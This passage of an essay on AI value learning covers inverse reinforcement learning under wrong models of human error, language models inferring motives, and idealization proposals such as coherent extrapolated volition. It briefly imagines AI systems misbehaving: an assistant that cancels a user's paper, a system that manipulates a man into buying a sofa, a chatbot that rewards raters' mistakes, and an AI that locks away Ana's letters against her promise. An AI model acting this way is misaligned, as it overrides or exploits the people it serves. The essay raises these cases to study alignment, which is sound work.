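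### When the mistake model is wrong

In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans work through a case of procrastination. A woman has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. She cares about it a good deal but leaves it until the last day. A perfectly rational person would do the task at once or not at all, because waiting has no benefit.

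Steinhardt and Evans ran two programs on her record. One modelled her as rational apart from random noise, and after six days it assigned a very high probability to the paper mattering less to her than the effort of writing it. When she finished the paper on day nine, the program attributed her choices mostly to noise, and its estimate returned roughly to where it had started. The other program allowed that she might give too much weight to immediate effort, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the paper. An assistant using the first program might have cancelled the paper on day six.

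Such an error can persist even as a model's predictions become more accurate. Steinhardt and Evans imagine somebody who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the real goal but gets a few details wrong could easily predict less accurately.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that the usual models of behaviour are all much simpler than the real relation between what people want and what they do. A system could use a long list of known biases instead, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say the list might omit important ones. They favour models that treat biases as reasonable ways to save time and mental effort. Armstrong and Mindermann had already judged this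 idea extremely difficult to apply. They added that it wrongly assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

### Learning the mistakes along with the values

If nobody can write down the right mistake model, perhaps a system can learn it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this with simulated people in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, the experiment that Shah described to Filan. Each simulated person moved around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One planned perfectly and five had a bias, such as looking only a few steps ahead or underestimating the risk of slipping. Shah's team also made a noisy version of each, making twelve simulated people in all.

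The system inferred the rewards from 8,000 demonstrations, then used them to plan the best route it could. The scores are the true reward this route earned, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

| How the system models the person | Average of all twelve | Perfect planner | Same planner with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Assumes noisy planning | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
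| Learns from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Learns, starting from nearly perfect planning | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Learns with no such start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Assumes perfect planning, with exact calculation | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

Learning the biases did better on average than assuming the wrong ones. But the first five methods all used a neural network that could plan only approximately. The method in the last row replaces the network with an exact calculation, which raised the score for the perfect planner by about ten points. Shah and colleagues concluded that the approximation lowered performance more than learning the biases raised it. The exact method also earned at least 87% with every noise-free biased person, although its assumption was false of all of them, but less than 9% when the perfect planner became noisy. So we can't judge how much harm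 a mistake model will do from how wrong it is.

Shah's team also tested how well each method predicted the simulated people's moves on new grids. For the perfect planner, the method with no starting assumption predicted 72.4% of moves, more than any other, although the rewards it inferred were nearly worthless. The exact method predicted only 25.7% but inferred the best rewards. This is partly because several moves are often equally good, so any one of them is hard to predict. Even so, this is the gap between prediction and values that Christiano had described.

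The study is limited because it used simulated agents on a grid with the same biases in every task, while real people's biases vary between tasks. Later work still needs assumptions, and the method of Schwarzer and colleagues depends on examples with known rewards.

### What language models change

People constantly tell each other what they think somebody wanted and where they think somebody went wrong. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, Armstrong proposed taking normative assumptions from remarks such as "he's being silly", which he regards as fragments of the models people have of one another. These models often agree. For instance, most people think drinking makes you less rational. Some remarks deserve more trust than others, and Armstrong would trust a relaxed person confiding in a computer more than a worker with an insecure job speaking in front of the whole office.

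Text is full of such remarks, and language models learn from text. A current model that reads about the man on the sofa will almost certainly answer that he wants to exercise and lacks the willpower, not that he hates exercise and perversely makes himself do it every morning. This seems the best reply to Armstrong's point about writing out a person's values by hand, because nobody has to do so.

Learning from people's writing does not refute the theorem, because writing is behaviour too, and someone still has to assume that what people say about motives is evidence about motives. But nearly everyone already makes this one assumption. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right that people agree about mistakes because they share normative assumptions, a system can probably learn those shared assumptions from what people have written.

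A system that learns a person's values will not necessarily act on them. For example, it could judge correctly that the man wants to exercise and use this knowledge to sell him a more comfortable sofa.

It is also unclear how far such judgements extend to cases unlike those in the text. Barman and colleagues, who apply the quus argument to language models, trained several small models to add and then tested them on longer numbers. Lucie-7B, trained on numbers of up to 30 digits, got 98.6% of sums right within that range, 13.6% with one or two more digits, and 2.3% with three or four more. Some of the other models added poorly even within their training range.

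These models are far weaker than the leading ones, and marking which digits belonged in the same column raised another small model's score on numbers three or four digits too long from 0 to 34%. The experiment therefore shows that a nearly perfect score on familiar cases can be a bad guide to unfamiliar ones, not that language models cannot learn addition. In a separate test, a larger model received an explicit rule for adding and got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it had followed the rule correctly in only 24 of those 90. A model could likewise agree with us about familiar motives without relying on our assumptions. We can check a model's sums, but nobody has a set of correct answers about what people value in situations that have never come up.

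De Font-Reaulx argues that a system can infer unseen values from the ends they serve. This argument looks stronger for a system trained on a lot of writing about why people want things. A language model can learn the usual reasons for keeping promises without watching Ana, and it could work out what each reason implies for the box of letters, but it would still have to find out which reason is Ana's.

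People disagree about what counts as a mistake, and the text they write reflects this. Some writers would take Ana's shame at handing over the letters as evidence that she made a mistake, and others would not. A language model can describe both views and estimate how many people hold each, but the more popular view may be wrong about Ana. She could read everything the model was trained on and still have to think about what she owes her friend.

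## Defining values by what people would want under better conditions

Suppose an AI could predict what Ana would conclude if she did that thinking. *Idealization* defines a person's values as, roughly, what the person would want under better conditions, such as more knowledge or more time to reflect. This could help with new cases, because the AI can predict what an improved Ana would do with the letters even though her record does not cover them. It could also help with mistakes, because the improved Ana can decide which of her habits are mistakes. The designer no longer has to list people's errors, but does have to say which conditions count as better. Philosophers had discussed such definitions for decades before Muehlhauser and Helm recommended them for machine ethics in 2012.

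### Three proposals

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is actually in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but his *volition* is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky proposes working out the volition of all of humanity in a similar way.

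The input is a readout of each living person's brain, or an approximate model of their mind, plus whatever the AI knows about the world. The AI predicts how people's wishes would change if they:

- knew more, as Fred would if he knew where the diamond was;
- thought faster, like somebody who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, and after another week sees how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear;
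- were more the people they wish they were, so that if Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing, the plan is not part of his volition;
- had grown up further together, in each other's company and not each in a padded cell.

The AI then acts where the resulting wishes agree. The strength of a preference counts as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong, settled preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Predictions count for less if they are very uncertain, if they contradict themselves, or if the person as they are now could not understand them. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about. If our remote future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot follow, that is a fair reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have,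 but a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake. Yudkowsky revised this part of the proposal within days, and wanted such rules at the start only if they would not stop people from agreeing on better ones. He calls the designers' version an "initial dynamic" because humanity's extrapolated wishes can replace the entire procedure.

The designers still choose whose minds to include, how to simulate their growing up and how to measure agreement. Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final procedures, each best by its own standard. He is content with any procedure that gives people a good world to live in.

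He left the extrapolation as "something complicated". Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define one exactly. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure for arriving at goals, instead of the goals themselves. Christiano's procedure begins with a record of how one person responds to what they see and read, and defines the person as the simplest program that fits the record. It then defines an imaginary environment in which this program has an extremely powerful computer and as long as it likes to think. Whatever goal the simulated person settles on becomes the AI's goal. The AI only has to make good guesses about how the simulation would end, without running it.

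The designer chooses the person, the record and the environment. The chosen environment improves the person's circumstances but leaves the mind unchanged, at least at first. The proposal relies on simplicity, but less dangerously than the method that Armstrong and Mindermann criticised. It uses simplicity to predict what the person would do in new situations, and the simulated person must then separate values from mistakes. Christiano did not think this was an adequate way to control an AI, but he thought it was the first exact goal that would not obviously lead to something terrible.

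Armstrong's 2019 research agenda idealizes much less. Its input is a person's *partial preferences*, which are comparisons the person makes in their own mental model of a situation while holding everything else fixed. Examples are "I would rather be rich than poor" and "this is much worse if there are witnesses". The AI finds these preferences by working out how the person would answer short hypothetical questions. The questions have to be short because a long one might create a preference the person did not have.

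The AI extends these comparisons to more situations and weights them by how strongly the person holds them. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, it then sorts them by level and combines them from the top down. For example, a wish to be a more generous person is at a higher level than ordinary wishes and increases the weight of the generous ones. The result is a utility function for that person at about that time. Armstrong removes preferences that rest on false beliefs, but does not use what the person would want after a thousand years of reflection, and a selfish person will get a selfish utility function.

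Armstrong openly makes the normative assumption that these comparisons in a person's head are what count as preferences. Because the comparisons are facts about the brain and not about behaviour, the 2018 theorem does not rule the approach out. But people still have to supply the definitions, the learning method and the rules for combining preferences (Future of Life Institute, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, 2019). Armstrong gave the approach at least a 10% chance of succeeding.

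Nobody is close to carrying out any of these proposals. *What Values May an AI Learn?*, a recent introduction to alignment, describes coherent extrapolated volition as a target for values that would still be good in a superintelligent AI, but one too complex to aim for soon. It also explains why ordinary training might miss even a modest idealization, in which "what the human wants" means whatever a person would approve of with full knowledge of the results. People who rate a chatbot's answers reward what they like given what they know, so a system that learns to predict their actual reactions, including their mistakes, will earn more reward than one that aims at their informed reactions. The chatbot in this example is simplified and learns its goals from scratch, whereas current language models first pick up something like human reasoning from human text. But any training signal from people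 as they are will still reward some of their mistakes.

### What makes the conditions ideal?

Kripke considered a similar move for addition, on which to mean plus is to be disposed to give the sum under ideal conditions. Kripke's objection, which Paul Boghossian developed in 1989, goes like this:

1. People's actual answers include mistakes, so a definition based on their answers needs conditions under which they make none.
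2. We can describe those conditions without mentioning correctness, or we can describe them as conditions in which people answer correctly.
3. If we leave correctness out, nothing guarantees that the answers will be right. Kripke wonders what he would say if someone stuffed his brain with enough extra matter to handle enormous numbers. He might add them, or he might go mad.
4. If we put correctness in, we assume that there is already a correct answer, and the definition was supposed to tell us what makes an answer correct.

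Boghossian's main contribution is to explain why no list of conditions, however long, can guarantee correct answers. Even with good light, sobriety and plenty of time, what people conclude depends on everything else they believe. Someone who sees a cow in perfect light may take it for a horse if they believe that the farmer disguises his horses as cows. Endlessly many beliefs could mislead a person like this, and all they have in common is that they lead to wrong answers. A physical description doesn't help either, because a calculator that malfunctions after a cosmic ray hits it still obeys the laws of physics, as a commenter on *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics* observed.

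Christiano's proposal doesn't specify what would make the simulated person's reasoning correct. He can state his conditions exactly because they consist of a program and a computer, but nothing in them prevents the person from going mad or accepting a bad argument after three hundred years. Similarly, a person who knew more and thought faster could still reason badly. Being more the person one wishes to be does seem to include a standard of correctness, but the AI can apply it only if it already knows which of Fred's attitudes express his wishes. Yudkowsky treats Fred's belief about hatred as something to keep and the hatred as something to reduce. Nearly everyone would agree, but this divides Fred's attitudes into values and mistakes before the extrapolation begins.

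Armstrong's agenda has a smaller version of this problem. It uses short questions to prevent manipulation, but every question changes a person a little. To tell which changes are manipulation and which are the person making up their mind, we need some idea of what they wanted beforehand.

Yudkowsky considered a safeguard, a *Last Judge* who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But the judge would be one of us, and could veto a good future because it was shocking, as well as a terrible one. Yudkowsky points out that most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there.

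### Values that the procedure creates

Perhaps there is no correct answer independent of the procedure. The sum of 68 and 57 is 125 whatever anyone would say, but perhaps a thing is valuable to Ana only because she would want it after reflection. The procedure would then constitute her values instead of detecting them. This seems to be roughly Yudkowsky's view. He proposes to take the reply he would give under the improved conditions and "call it the right answer". In a June 2004 mailing-list message, he added that the collective volition "is not an external thing" that a separate AI tries to satisfy.

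In 2005 the philosopher David Enoch asked why someone who thinks a person's attitudes create her values should appeal to the attitudes she would have under better conditions. We prefer to read a clock in good light because the time doesn't depend on us and good light helps us see it. Someone who thinks attitudes create values can't give that kind of reason for preferring informed attitudes. The person's present attitudes could create values too, and it is not obvious why the informed ones should overrule them.

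One answer is that people already want this idealization. Fred wants box A only to get the diamond, so he would thank anybody who corrected him. That seems right in Fred's case, but it is less convincing for deeper changes. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to go "as we wish that extrapolated". If this refers to Fred's current wishes, they may come from the ignorance that idealization is meant to remove. If it refers to the wishes he would have after idealization, the AI needs another procedure to find out what those are. This is the same regress that began when the sceptic asked what "count" meant.

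In his 2021 essay *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith is sympathetic to the idea but finds it unsatisfying. Different procedures for idealizing a person could lead to different values, and if values depend only on attitudes, no further fact makes one procedure the right one. Carlsmith still sees a point in reflection, since an improved version of yourself might give excellent advice. But at some point you have to choose what to care about, and you cannot always make that choice by working out what someone wiser would say.

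A more cautious reply is to follow idealized wishes only where different idealizations agree. Yudkowsky's later post *What I Think, If Not Why* proposes something like this. The AI would consider all the stable positions that human reflection might reach, and do what has the most coherent support among them. This would probably rule out a great deal. For example, Fred has never heard of paperclips or the solar system, but hardly any way of improving him would make him want to turn the solar system into paperclips. If the idealizations disagree only about which of several wonderful futures is best, that disagreement is acceptable.

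Someone still has to decide which idealizations to include. A year in a monastery and a year on a debating team might both seem like improvements, but including one rather than the other may change what the idealizations on the list agree on. All the idealizations on a list could also share the same mistake.

### The order of the arguments

Wei Dai's worry about simulated lives also applies to a person who keeps all their real memories. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* thought it trivially true that they would have ended up with different values if they had read Yudkowsky before the philosopher Peter Singer instead of after.

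The conclusion a person draws from moral arguments seems to depend on the order in which she hears them. In questions of fact, this would be a sign of error, because someone who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability reaches the same conclusion whichever piece of evidence comes first. Suppose Ana made a promise to a friend who has since died, and she hears two arguments about whether it still binds her. One is that promises exist so that people can make plans, and the dead no longer make any. The other is that her friend trusted her, and nobody is left who could release her from her word. If she hears the argument about plans first, she may attribute the one about trust to grief. If she hears the argument about trust first, she may think the one about plans explains why promises are useful but not why they bind her. Ten arguments can be heard in more than 3.6 million orders, and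 Ana may have no view about which is right.

Wei Dai suggested learning a person's values in two stages. The AI first learns only how the person would like their life to go while they work out what they value. They might want a safe place to think, other people to talk to and some help from the AI, with nothing powerful pushing them towards a conclusion. The AI then predicts such lives and learns the person's values only from them.

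Shah replied that this contains a mistake model too. It assumes that anything people do could be mistaken, except what they say about how they want their lives to go. He thought this model was better than most but might still be wrong. People may ask not to be manipulated, yet be better off letting the AI argue with them about what they care about. Wei Dai agreed, and admitted to wanting this protection only because there was no safe way to let an AI do the persuading. Shah said the values the AI learned might still be close enough to the true ones for a great future.

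The commenter who had read Singer objected that nobody can describe the standard that would make such values true, or one model of people's mistakes the best. Shah granted that he was assuming there is a best way to make these judgements, but did not insist that it was independent of our judgement. If it depends on our judgement, Enoch can ask why we should prefer it to the judgements we make now.

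### Ana's letters

Armstrong has since worked on *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept to situations where features that had always occurred together no longer do. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he explains that a concept sometimes has one natural successor and sometimes several. Energy in the theory of relativity is a recognisable successor to the older concept, but "temperature" now has two successors, a quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold.

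His example for AI uses pictures of smiling people with "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with "sad" written on them. A system rewarded for the happy pictures cannot determine whether the smile or the word earns the reward. His group has published a benchmark in which a system has to detect when the smile and the word don't match, and produce a candidate for each reading instead of picking one without flagging the ambiguity.

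In Ana's record, as in the pictures, two features always occurred together. Until her friend died, everyone she kept a promise to had her word and was also alive to be let down. A system that detected this could at least ask her about it. Armstrong does not think there is a true essence of human value that would settle every such case, so he sees no proof that extending our values must work, or that it must fail. He counts the route from "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a success, although the phrase's writers did not intend it. It surely was a success, but we are judging it by values it helped to give us.

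Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal for all of humanity, but we can apply its improvements to Ana alone. Suppose her friend left a note in a drawer releasing Ana from the promise. If Ana knew about it, she would hand over the letters whichever of the two values she holds. Now suppose there is no note. Ana firmly believes the promise binds her, but she would give in because the children are standing in front of her. If she also wishes she were better at standing up to people, the improved Ana would burn the letters.

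The case is difficult when there is no note, nobody is pressing Ana, and she has never decided what she owes the dead. Even if she knew every relevant fact, and no matter how fast she could think, she might decide to burn the letters after hearing the arguments in one order and to hand them over after hearing them in another. Yudkowsky advises leaving the options open in such cases and waiting for a decision, so the AI might lock the letters in a safe. This is nearly neutral for the children, since they may get the letters later. But Ana promised to burn them, and if promises to the dead bind, she is breaking hers for as long as the letters stay in the safe.
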